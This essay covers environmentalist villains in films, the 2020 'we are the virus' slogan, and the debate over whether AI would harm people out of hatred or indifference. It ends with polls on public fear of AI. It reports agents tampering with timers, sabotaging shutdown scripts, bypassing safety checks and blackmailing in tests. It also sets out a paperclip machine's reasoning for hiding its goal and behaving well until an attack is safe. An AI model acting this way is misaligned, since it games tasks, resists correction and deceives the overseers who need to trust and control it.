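Michael Svoboda, who teaches writing at George Washington University, accused *Infinity War* of a "toxic message: environmentalism = mass murder" in a review for Yale Climate Connections (2018). Thanos seems selfless, and none of the heroes offers a better way to live within limits, such as educating and empowering women, which tends to lower birth rates peacefully. Svoboda also described a pattern in these plots, in which a villain draws attention to a real problem and proposes an atrocity to solve it, the heroes stop the atrocity, and everyone forgets the problem. He noted that nobody mentions population or the environment in the second *Kingsman* film.

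Environmentalists had complained about *Rainbow Six* much earlier. Paul Watson, the Canadian anti-whaling activist, called it "a vicious defamation". The first printing was two million copies, according to Kirkus Reviews. A columnist for the farming magazine Farm Progress (2013) called Clancy's plot "totally plausible". Carr (2023) argued in *We Don't Need Another Green Anti-Hero*, an article in the Sierra Club's magazine, that films and television portray environmentalists as scolds, hypocrites or killers, and that this makes it harder to recruit people to the movement.

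Some conservatives think environmentalists are well cast as villains. The Washington Examiner's *Do environmentalists care about human life?* (2019) quotes the critic Sonny Bunch, who wrote that they make good villains "because they want to make your real life worse," meaning that they want to lower people's standard of living. That may be a fair complaint about some policies, but lowering living standards is very different from killing half the universe. Researchers have counted more than 27,100 attacks by radical environmentalists and animal-rights activists over 38 years, and 99.7 per cent of them injured nobody.

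Such villains appear in the most systematic study of the question, Gould's (2025) *There's Terrorism in The Lorax?*, which examined 32 influential films from 1972 to 2023 in which characters use or plan violence for environmental reasons. Gould rated how severe the violence was in each film and how far the film justified it. The more severe the violence, the less the films tended to justify it (a correlation of −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This is less damning than it sounds, because hardly any film would endorse killing billions of people for any cause. Gould also did all the rating himself.

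Gould also found that the violence comes across as largely or fully justified in 20 of the 32 films, so Hollywood has not simply turned environmentalists into villains. The heroes of *Avatar* (2009) fight for a forest, and audiences cheer them. But sympathetic characters usually have another motive, such as defending their families or their land, while characters who care only about the environment are more often the killers. This supports a narrower version of Svoboda's complaint, that popular films rarely portray someone who fights for nature alone as right.

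Defenders reply that these films bring environmental worries to people who would never watch a documentary. Andy Crump wrote in The Week's *Godzilla* that *King of the Monsters*, in its extravagant way, "pleads for environmental stewardship". Barnstone's *Movies with climate change commentary that went under the radar* counts *Kingsman* among films with a climate message. Directors may also have few alternatives. Several said that realistic climate films are hard to finance because they are depressing and ask audiences to change their ways, according to ArtsJournal's *Why Isn’t Hollywood Actively Taking On Climate Change?* (2019), a digest of a New York Times report.

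The writer for The Conversation defends *Endgame* on different grounds, as an expression of people's fear that they will have to give up too much to save the environment. When Captain America mentions an improvement in the environment, Black Widow threatens to throw a sandwich at him. The heroes then give up the restored world to get back the people they love. This is a perceptive description of why people resist change, but it assumes that a healthy planet requires losing half of everyone's family, which is Thanos's premise. The same writer warns that such clichés can reinforce the fears they express.

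The defence works better for *King of the Monsters* than for *Kingsman*, though critics disagree about how seriously the former treats the environmental crisis. A reviewer for the Australian magazine Overland thought it paid "mere lip-service" to the crisis, while a writer for the fan site Kaiju United (2023) read it as a warning against people like Jonah, who would use an environmental crisis as an excuse for cruelty. *Kingsman* gives its villain a lisp and drops the subject when he dies. According to a writer for the student newspaper The Diamondback (2023), climate change itself had begun to replace the environmentalist as the threat.

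### "We are the virus", spring 2020

The slogan also spread outside fiction during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. On 17 March 2020 a Twitter user welcomed the fall in air and water pollution and concluded, "Coronavirus is Earth's vaccine. We're the virus." The environmental magazine Grist reported that the post had received nearly 300,000 likes and more than 70,000 retweets. One person replied, "The problem is not people," and called the idea "ecofash", short for eco-fascist.

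Many of the animal stories that spread with the slogan were false. *Harmless tweets or hidden ecofascist threat?*, a student blog post from Wellesley College, lists stories about swans in the canals of Venice, wild boar in Barcelona, and elephants in Yunnan that got drunk on corn wine and fell asleep in a garden. The swans were on Burano, a nearby island where they are common, and the dolphins also reported in Venice were off Sardinia. A writer for the American Historical Association attributed the dolphins' appeal to a hope that nature would recover quickly if people stopped polluting for a few weeks.

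Parodies followed within days. On 26 March somebody posted a picture of hire scooters dumped in dark water and wrote that they were "finally returning to the river". In April another user claimed to have photographed the newly clean air from a back garden, but attached the Windows XP wallpaper of a green hill under a blue sky. The parodies used the same words as the earnest posts, so the number of times people used the phrase would be a poor measure of how many believed it.

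At the end of March, photographs circulated of stickers on British lampposts that carried the logo of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion and read "Corona is the cure, humans are the disease". The slogan repeats Smith's claim, but with the virus as the cure instead of the machines. Jackson (2020), an expert on the far right, traced the images to a fake account in the group's name. A writer for New Statesman (2020) attributed the stickers to far-right activists trying to discredit the group. Keele University's *Beware far-right arguments disguised as environmentalism* is more cautious, and quotes an Extinction Rebellion spokeswoman who thought the account was fake but didn't know who ran it. If the stickers were meant to discredit the group, whoever made them expected the public to believe that an environmentalist could want people dead.

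Many critics called the slogan eco-fascist. Eco-fascism combines concern for nature with authoritarian and usually racist politics. Ms. Magazine's *Seemingly Innocent Social Media Posts Reveal Dark Side of Environmentalism* (2020) connected it to the men who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch and shoppers in El Paso in 2019, both of whom blamed immigrants for environmental damage. Someone who repeats the slogan is blaming everyone rather than particular groups, and so is not yet close to the killers' view. The New Statesman writer also thought it would be hard to call everyone who used the phrase an eco-fascist.

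The slogan can still make people more open to that view. Once they accept that there are too many humans, somebody has to decide which ones are surplus, and few people include themselves. *No One Is A Virus* (2023), published by Environmental History Now, objects that the word "we" also hides who is responsible, including the companies that produce most of the pollution. COVID-19 fit the role of cure especially poorly, since it mostly killed old people, and in many countries the poor died at higher rates than the rich.

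The air did get cleaner, but this counted against the slogan, because the population hadn't fallen. People had driven, flown and manufactured less. Corinne Le Quéré and her colleagues estimated that in early April 2020 the world's daily carbon dioxide emissions were 17 per cent lower than the year before. The other 83 per cent of emissions continued while much of humanity stayed at home, mostly because power stations, factories and heating systems were still burning fossil fuels.

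## Hatred or indifference: do these stories misdescribe AI risk? The debate from 2008 to 2026

Agent Smith, VIKI and Ultron each form an opinion of humanity before they attack it, and so do the human villains who share their views. Many of the researchers who worry most about AI accept that a machine might one day kill everyone, but they think the films are wrong about why. In their view, a dangerous machine would not need an opinion of people.

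### An argument without a verdict

The best-known statement of this view is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, explains the line by comparing people to woolly mammoths and moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand. Humans wiped out both while pursuing other goals.

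Yudkowsky later broke the argument into numbered premises and asked the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) which he denied. The first, the orthogonality thesis, implies that a clever machine is not automatically kind. The second is that a machine can harm you without hating you, because by leaving you alive it gives up whatever it could have made from you. Caplan agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge.

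Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A machine pursues some goal and gives little or no weight to what happens to people.
2. It is capable enough to get its way when people object.
3. People use land, energy or materials that it could use, or they might try to stop it.
4. It therefore harms them.

Such a machine may know exactly how many species humans have driven to extinction, but the number has no effect on what it does.

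The argument shows that a machine could do enormous harm without hating anyone. People who use it against the films sometimes confuse this with the claim that a machine could never hate anyone, or act as if it did, which the argument doesn't show.

### Paperclips, step by step

The paperclip machine comes from Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Its only goal, which a well-meaning team of programmers gives it by mistake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark calls the example deliberately silly and adds one from chess to show that an intelligent machine can have a foolish goal. In "losing chess" the aim is to lose, and the computers that compete at it are about as clever as the ones that play to win.

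The problem is the phrase "as many as possible". A machine told to make a thousand paperclips could stop at a thousand, but this one can always use another mine or factory. In Bostrom's version, it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space.

Human bodies would add very few paperclips to the total. An adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for roughly four paperclips, so everyone alive would supply about 33 billion. The Earth contains more than fifty million billion times as much iron as that. Yudkowsky's line about atoms, taken literally, therefore gives the weakest reason for killing people. A strict maximiser would still use the iron in their bodies, but it could leave that until last. It would have stronger reasons to kill people because they live where the factories could go and because they might interfere.

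Bostrom writes that the machine would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal." It wouldn't need pride or a fear of death to do so. If its makers changed its goal to staplers, it would make fewer paperclips, and until they change it, it would judge the change only by its effect on the number of paperclips.

The machine might not attack at once. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that people will switch it off if it leaves them alone, and that they will certainly do so if it attacks and fails. An attack with a 20 per cent chance of failure would greatly increase its risk of being switched off, so it has good reason to be helpful and polite until it can attack with a lower risk, such as 0.1 per cent. This crude calculation leaves out everything the machine could gain by persuasion or bribery, but it suggests that a calculating machine would behave well for as long as an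 attack was risky, and that people could learn little about its goal from its good behaviour until then.

Bostrom used the same reasoning about fixed goals to reach a hopeful conclusion. A machine that truly wanted to help people would not choose to become one that didn't, just as a real friend would not want to start wishing you harm. In 2003 he thought that building superintelligence soon, with great care, would probably reduce the overall danger to humanity, and he named environmental destruction among the problems it could solve. This is a difficulty for stories in which an AI condemns humanity for harming the environment, because a machine capable of exterminating people could presumably repair the damage instead.

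Choosing a helpful goal is difficult. Michael Prinzing points out in *Friendly superintelligent AI* that most of the final goals people could give an AI can be achieved in "perverse" ways. A machine told to make people happy could drug them, as the humanoids do in "With Folded Hands".

### Ants, rhinos and Agent Smith's evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* criticises news stories about AI that are illustrated with an armed robot. The institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, finds three misconceptions in them: that a dangerous machine would be conscious, that it would be evil, and that it would be a robot. It argues that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile does not care whether the missile has feelings, and that an AI with no body could still do great damage through an internet connection, partly by paying people to help it or tricking them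 into doing so.

To show that AI could harm people without being evil, the institute compares humanity to ants. Hardly anyone hates ants, but if an anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric dam, the ants will drown. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) uses a real case, the West African black rhino. People drove it to extinction because they were cleverer than the rhinos and had other plans for the animals' land and horns, not because they were "rhino-haters".

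These comparisons rely on much the same facts as the ecological verdict on humanity. Smith would cite the rhino as evidence of human guilt, whereas Tegmark cites it as a precedent for what happens when one species becomes much cleverer than another. If Tegmark is right, a machine that wiped out humanity would be treating humans as they have treated other species, and would have no better claim than they do to be the cure.

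The comparisons illustrate indifference but are weaker as proof of it. People have also spent a lot of money protecting rhinos, and engineers sometimes move a dam to save a rare fish. The weaker species' fate depends on whether the stronger one cares about it, and the argument starts from the premise that the machine doesn't care about humans.

### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to justify that first step in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers do not write an AI's goals the way programmers write code. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its developers want, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. An AI's preferences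 could end up just as loosely connected to what its developers were rewarding.

This changes the paperclip story, in which somebody gives the machine a clear instruction and it obeys too well. In the book, the machine ends up with goals that nobody gave it, and more careful wording would not help. This machine is further from VIKI than Bostrom's is, because VIKI starts from a rule that people wrote.

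The book also contains a long story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer and releases an engineered disease to get people out of its way. Sable makes no complaint about them. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, says Yudkowsky and Soares often use fairy tales, parables and science fiction. It calls these entertaining and plausible on their face, but says it is very hard to support claims about a machine that may never exist and that people may not be able to understand if it does. Sable's story shows how an indifferent machine could kill everyone, but not how likely that is.

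### What the films get wrong

If these researchers are right, a dangerous machine would be unlikely to hate people or to explain itself, since explaining itself would warn its victims. A speech makes sense only if the machine has already won, as Colossus has when it broadcasts to the world, or wants something from the listener, as Smith does from Morpheus.

Pleading wouldn't work on a paperclip machine either. Professor Barnhardt's request for a second chance makes sense because Klaatu is judging humanity. A paperclip machine could agree that humans deserve a second chance and still build over their farmland, because what people deserve doesn't affect how many paperclips it can make.

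The films also assume that a machine's intelligence gives its opinion of humanity some authority. Bostrom partly agrees, because he thinks a superintelligence could do ethics better than people can, as far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. But Yudkowsky's first premise includes a denial of *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who knows what is right must have some motive to do it. If he is right, a machine could work out what it owes to people, or to whales, and not care, so its decision to kill everyone would not be evidence that everyone deserved it.

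The last mistake is to show humans winning a long war. Tegmark argues that such a war is possible in the *Terminator* films only because their machines are not much cleverer than people. With a large enough gap, he writes, "you get not a battle but a slaughter." He imagines elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether humans might one day kill them all. The elephants don't threaten humans, so they can't see why humans would want to, and they could hardly guess that people would carve tusks into ornaments. The calculation about risk supports the same conclusion, since a machine that expected to lose a war would not start one.

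Screenwriters have good reasons for all of these choices. A film in which an unseen machine kills everyone in one afternoon, for reasons nobody discovers, would be short and unsatisfying. Bostrom has warned of a "good-story bias", in which people find a future more believable because it would make a good plot.

### What the films get right

Several of the machines take a goal too literally, the failure Bostrom warned about. Ultron and Colossus do this with the goal of peace. VIKI is a less clear case because she reinterprets her laws.

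The films are also right that such a machine would resist being stopped, as HAL and Skynet do. Screenwriters usually attribute this resistance to fear or rage, but a machine with no feelings would also have a reason to resist, because staying switched on is an instrumental goal.

Bostrom also warned of a "false utopia", a world that seems desirable at first but has irreversibly lost something people need to flourish. That description fits "With Folded Hands", which Jack Williamson published 56 years earlier.

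The idea that an AI would condemn humanity for harming nature has the least support. But somebody might give a powerful AI the goal of protecting other species, and it might then remove people because they were in the way. This would look just like the end of a film about a machine that condemns humanity, and the AI might even quote the same extinction figures, but it would be another case of an AI taking its goal too literally.

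### How Tegmark uses the virus speech

Tegmark quotes most of Smith's speech in *Life 3.0*, in a chapter about possible futures with superintelligent AI. He uses it to express a feeling that some humans have, rather than an AI's motive. He writes that most people he knows are horrified by the idea of human extinction, but a few are so angry about how humans treat each other and other living things that they hope something more deserving will replace us.

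He then questions whether they would get what they hope for. A civilisation isn't better just because it is more powerful, and the goals of the machines that replaced us might be "pathetically banal". In an example he adapts from the roboticist Hans Moravec, humans receive a radio message from space that contains a computer program, and they run it. The program becomes an AI that covers the solar system with factories. The last humans die believing that it must be doing something magnificent, but it is building antennas to send the same message to somebody else. Tegmark calls the message a cosmic version of a computer virus, so the machine is the plague in his example, as it is in the *Matrix* sequels.

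A few pages earlier, Tegmark does allow that an AI might condemn people on environmental grounds. He suggests it could see them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. It might worry that they would set off their hydrogen bombs by accident, or it might disapprove of their "reckless planet management", which is causing a mass extinction. He doesn't say how likely any of these is, and he adds that the AI's reasons might be too complicated for us to understand. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book for the Future of Life Institute, includes the threat, the nuisance and the waste of resources but leaves out the disapproval.

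Tegmark doesn't explain why an AI would care about the planet. Intelligence alone would not make it care, so the concern would have to come from its makers or its training.

### Machines made out of human writing

That possibility is the best reply defenders of the films have. Bostrom wrote that artificial minds "need not" share human motives, and was careful not to say that they will not. In 2003 few people expected the most capable AI systems to learn mainly by predicting human writing, which contains a great deal of spite, prejudice and self-loathing.

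The Daily Beast's *Fear of An AI Planet* (2015) makes this argument about films. It contrasts HAL, who frightened audiences because he was so unlike them, with newer machines that are too much like the people who built them. Ultron learns from records of Tony Stark and turns Stark's dislike of himself into hatred of everyone. In *Ex Machina* (2015), an inventor builds an android called Ava with data from his search engine. She manipulates a young man into helping her escape and leaves him for dead, which the columnist considers very human behaviour.

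In a real case in 2023, somebody connected a language model to the internet, called it ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter that humans were destructive and selfish, and that it had to eliminate them before they did more harm to the planet. It achieved nothing else. ChaosGPT produced this justification for a goal it already had, probably because characters with such goals talk this way in the stories and arguments it had learned from.

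A researcher could correctly reply that copying hateful words is not the same as hating people. But if an AI with access to money, weapons or laboratories acted out the part of Agent Smith, its victims wouldn't care whether its hatred was real. The Future of Life Institute reasons the same way about missiles. The indifference argument therefore can't rule out a machine that behaves like the ones in films. Experiments can test whether training on such stories makes this behavior more likely.

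Imitating human writing could also make AI safer, since people write about kindness and restraint. A system that had learned human motives might spare people for reasons a paperclip machine would not have.

### Whether the indifferent machine is also a story

Some sceptics think the researchers have replaced one piece of science fiction with another. In his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope" and says it is worth discussing because so many influential people have come to believe in it. He also doubts that intelligence brings limitless ambition, and says the cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who mostly lay around playing video games.

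People on the other side acknowledge that concerns about AI risk resemble these stories. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI and human survival, describes the alignment problem as a refinement of fears found in *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler's essay "Darwin among the Machines" and Asimov's laws. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who first described how a clever machine could design a cleverer one, remarked that people rarely discussed controlling such a machine outside science fiction. In a passage Tegmark quotes, he added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

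An idea that begins in fiction can still come true, as space travel did. The sceptics are more persuasive when they point to particular assumptions that make a good plot but have little other support. In many versions of the indifference story, one machine suddenly pulls far ahead and then pursues a single goal for ever. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that technology has mostly improved gradually and that the leading team is usually only a little ahead. So far Hanson's description fits better, since several companies now release models of similar ability within months of each other. But AI also does a growing share of the work on new AI, so progress may not stay gradual.

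The argument could hold even without a sudden leap. Many machines that gained power slowly could still crowd people out, although people would have more time to notice and respond.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify what optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about. They took interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, broke each guest's argument into premises, and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On human extinction risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships.

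The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block attacks by hostile ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. But both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, but these two disagree only about whether humanity will survive. They take for granted that it deserves to, which is the question that divides Ultron and the Avengers.

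### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, AI companies have let language models control computers as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers and outside testers have published many reports of agents misbehaving. In most of them, the agent either exploits a loophole in its task or keeps going when it should have stopped.

Gaming a task means getting the reward without doing the work. In 2025 the testing organisation METR reported that a model told to make a program run faster had tampered with the timer instead. METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. This is similar to the problem Bostrom's programmers face, because the model could state what the user wanted but its training had rewarded a good score.

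Excessive persistence can look more sinister. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some models working on maths problems sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. In reports from 2026, when agents were working alone for longer, they bypassed permissions and safety checks that kept them from finishing a task, or treated a routine instruction as permission to do far more than anyone had intended. A few laboratory tests came closer to a thriller, with models blackmailing a fictional executive who planned to replace them. None of these agents acted because it had concluded that humans were ruining the planet.

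People who hold the indifference view can fairly claim that they predicted this behavior, which has so far appeared on a small scale. The agents removed obstacles, including some that people had put there on purpose, without apparent ill will. But the most important part of the indifference argument has not been observed, because these agents mostly had limited tasks and stopped when the tasks were done, and none had the power to get its way once people noticed.

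Sceptics can fairly reply that the failures look like those of faulty software or an overeager employee, and that people usually caught them. That is a good reason not to treat each report as a sign of impending disaster, but a weaker one to expect the same of more capable agents, which will be harder to catch.

Defenders of the films can point to the resistance to shutdown, which screenwriters were describing in the 1960s, and to the blackmail, which looks more like imitation of a human villain than the behaviour of a paperclip machine. But no real agent is known to have judged humanity and condemned it. Testers may have missed some cases, because contempt is much harder to check for than cheating, and a machine that had condemned humanity would have good reason to hide it while people could still switch it off.

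## How common the trope is and what the public fears: counts and surveys, 2018 to 2026

No real AI is known to have condemned humanity, but people may expect one to if they have seen it often enough in fiction. That would require the trope to be common and its audience to take it seriously. Dangerous machines are common in films, though machines that judge the whole human species seem much rarer. Most Americans now worry about AI, but pollsters have mostly asked how worried they are and have rarely asked why they think a machine would attack.

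### Counting machines in films and novels

In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, Boyd sorted 157 films by how they end. In 81 (52 per cent), an AI becomes dangerous and somebody stops it. In 56 (36 per cent), AI causes no catastrophe for humanity as a whole. In the other 20 (13 per cent), the machines win. These figures are a rough guide, since Boyd is a science fiction author and enthusiast, and the article is a little inconsistent. It puts the share of films that end in doom at roughly one in nine, but its totals give about one in eight, and at one point it mentions only 61 films.

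The counts are also based on how the films end, not on the machines' motives. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* is classed as a film in which the machines win, although most people survive. A killer doll that somebody destroys is classed as a threat averted, and so is Skynet in the first *Terminator* film. The 56 films without a catastrophe are not all about friendly robots. They include *Her* (2013), in which AI companions outgrow the people who love them and leave, and *Blade Runner*.

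*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a paper about using science fiction to improve how robots behave, comes closer to motives. It covers 13,058 moments from 783 works, and a language model tagged the reasons why the AI or robot misbehaved. The most frequent reasons were:

| Why the machine made a bad decision | Share |
|---|---|
| It misread its instructions | 14.8% |
| It weighed total benefit against total harm ("utilitarian calculation") | 14.6% |
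| Its goals pulled in different directions | 11.9% |
| It misjudged a risk | 11.3% |
| It drew the wrong conclusion | 5.9% |
| It was protecting itself | 5.1% |

The paper lists twenty reasons, and none of them mentions the environment or a low opinion of humanity. "Utilitarian calculation" probably includes some judgments of humanity. It would cover VIKI's takeover in *I, Robot*, but also a robot's decision to save Spooner from drowning instead of a girl. Some reasons appear twice under slightly different names, such as "lacks empathy" and "lack of empathy", or "mission prioritization" and "mission priority". The paper also counts moments rather than works, with an average of about 17 moments per work, so a long series with many robots can count for more than a short film with one.

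Even so, the most common reason on the list is that the machine misunderstood what people wanted, not that it hated them. Such a misunderstanding is close to what researchers mean by misalignment. Self-preservation, Skynet's motive, is only about a third as common.

*Untold AI*, a 2018 series of blog posts by Sci-fi Interfaces, sorted films and television shows by the lesson each teaches about AI, then compared those lessons with what computer scientists had said was important. Twelve lessons matched nothing the scientists had named, and Sci-fi Interfaces argued that people should stop telling such stories or at least tell audiences that they are pure fiction. Two of the twelve concern whether an AI is legally a person.

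The lesson "AI will seek to subjugate us" was not among the twelve. Sci-fi Interfaces matched it with two of the scientists' aims, preventing an AI from doing what people don't want and making its goals agree with theirs. The match is reasonable, but the lesson doesn't cover why the machine wants to subjugate people. The lesson could come from a film about a machine that despises people or from one about a machine that misreads its instructions, and researchers would find the second much more realistic.

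*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* makes the broader claim that most shows about AI failure are variations on *The Terminator*, in which a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. Boyd's figures can't confirm this, because a threat counted as averted may be to everyone or to one family.

Boyd's article does allow a small count of the trope itself. It describes five common kinds of AI threat and gives examples of each, which come to 25 different films. Here they are again, sorted by what the machine does and whom it condemns:

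| What happens | Films | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A machine condemns humankind and acts on it | *Colossus*, *The Matrix*, *I, Robot*, *Atlas* | 4 |
| A weapon or security system gets out of hand | *WarGames*, *The Terminator*, *Screamers*, *Stealth*, *Eagle Eye*, *Outside the Wire*, the last two *Mission: Impossible* films | 8 |
| A machine at home becomes too close or too controlling | *Demon Seed*, *Smart House*, *Her*, *M3GAN*, *M3GAN 2.0*, *Afraid*, *Subservience* | 7 |
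| An artificial person wants freedom or recognition | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell*, *Ex Machina*, *The Creator*, *Companion* | 5 |
| A machine judges one person | *Mercy* | 1 |

Four of the 25 fit the trope. Some of the other placements are debatable, such as that of *Outside the Wire* (2021), in which an android wants to fire nuclear missiles at the United States to stop its wars. He condemns one country rather than humanity. Two of the four, *The Matrix* and *I, Robot*, include the charge that humans harm the Earth, and only Agent Smith in *The Matrix* makes it his main complaint. Proteus in *Demon Seed* objects to mining the sea but doesn't condemn humanity for it.

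Boyd chose these films as examples of danger, so friendly robots are missing, and another critic would have chosen different films. *Age of Ultron*, which Boyd discusses elsewhere in the article, would have been a fifth case. A count of titles also doesn't reflect how many people saw each film. *Age of Ultron* earned about $1.4 billion at the box office, and *The Matrix* is far better known than *Screamers*. The trope may therefore account for only a small share of the films made but a larger share of those audiences remember.

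### Hopes and fears in Britain, 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report on how people portray AI and why it matters. According to the report, popular stories concentrate on humanlike robots and on extreme outcomes, wonderful or terrible, which could misinform public debate and affect research funding and regulation. The concern was reasonable, but the report drew on workshops rather than a survey, so it can't establish what the public believes.

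The following year, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. The survey covered four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had paired in their earlier study of 300 works. People hope that AI will let them live longer, but fear losing their humanity. They hope for an easier life but fear becoming obsolete, and they hope for artificial companions but fear losing touch with one another. They also hope that AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn on them. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, uses the same scheme to discuss films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*, and points out that whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on control.

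Only two of the eight ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer, excited more people than they worried. The best-known ideas were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. When Cave and his colleagues asked what AI was, 42 per cent of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent said it meant robots.

The last figure seems to reflect the influence of films, because most AI in 2019 was software that recommended videos or filtered email. But people could also have got the idea from toys, news photographs or factory robots. The fourth fear, that AI will turn on us, covers everything from a revolt by enslaved machines to an AI condemning humanity, so the survey doesn't show how many people feared an AI that, like Agent Smith, sees humans as a virus.

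### How many Americans are worried

Americans have become much more negative about AI since then. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Pew introduced the question slightly differently in 2021, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

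Strong opinions of AI are also mostly negative. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

Fear of extinction is harder to measure, because the answer depends heavily on the question:

| Poll of Americans | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
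| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% think it likely |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that AI systems "could potentially" threaten survival. That wording makes it easy to agree, since somebody who thinks the chance is 2 per cent could truthfully answer "very concerned". Roser fairly concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the poll does not show that most of them expect to die. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another September poll, in which about two thirds saw a moderate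 risk.

The 2023 figure comes from 20,810 adults whom YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. YouGov's 46 per cent is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent three years later, because threatening human survival is a weaker idea than ending the human race, and because Quinnipiac telephones random numbers while YouGov uses a panel that people sign up to join.

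Roser left such opt-in polls out of the comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to randomly selected people, 3 per cent did. Opt-in polls are likely to be most misleading about beliefs that few people hold, because a small number of careless or joking answers can outnumber the real ones. A poll about a machine that wants to punish humanity could easily have this problem.

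Many people who fear extinction from AI don't seem to think about it much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters. Of those polled, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

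Some of them may think that extinction is far off, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may not have considered the question until the pollster asked, and a familiar film plot would make "likely" an easy answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, describes Americans' knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep". If so, films could supply many of the details people lack, but neither survey shows that they do.

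### What people think would go wrong

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked the most useful question here, which was about who would do the harm. It found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, and 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm. When they had to choose, more people feared someone like Richmond Valentine in *Kingsman* than a machine like Ultron.

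A third of the population is still a lot of people, and the rest may also fear autonomous machines, though less strongly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Neither question distinguishes between a machine that hates people, one that has judged them, one that is pursuing some other goal and one that has broken down. Someone who has read Yudkowsky and someone who has only seen *The Terminator* would give the same answer. A better question would offer these four explanations as options, along with "because somebody told it to" and "I don't know". Pollsters should also ask where people first came across the idea, though they may misremember.

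For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios, based on reported incidents, about failures by an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, someone asks for recipes without nuts because a friend is allergic. Eight experts checked what kind of failure each scenario illustrated, and the researchers then surveyed 960 Americans. Most knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but many were unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data.

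The study suggests that people learn a good deal about AI from using it. Someone who has watched a chatbot make up a country may find it harder to imagine the same technology as an infallible judge of humanity, but may also worry more about giving it any power. The study wasn't about rogue machines, so it can't show that people have stopped believing in them.

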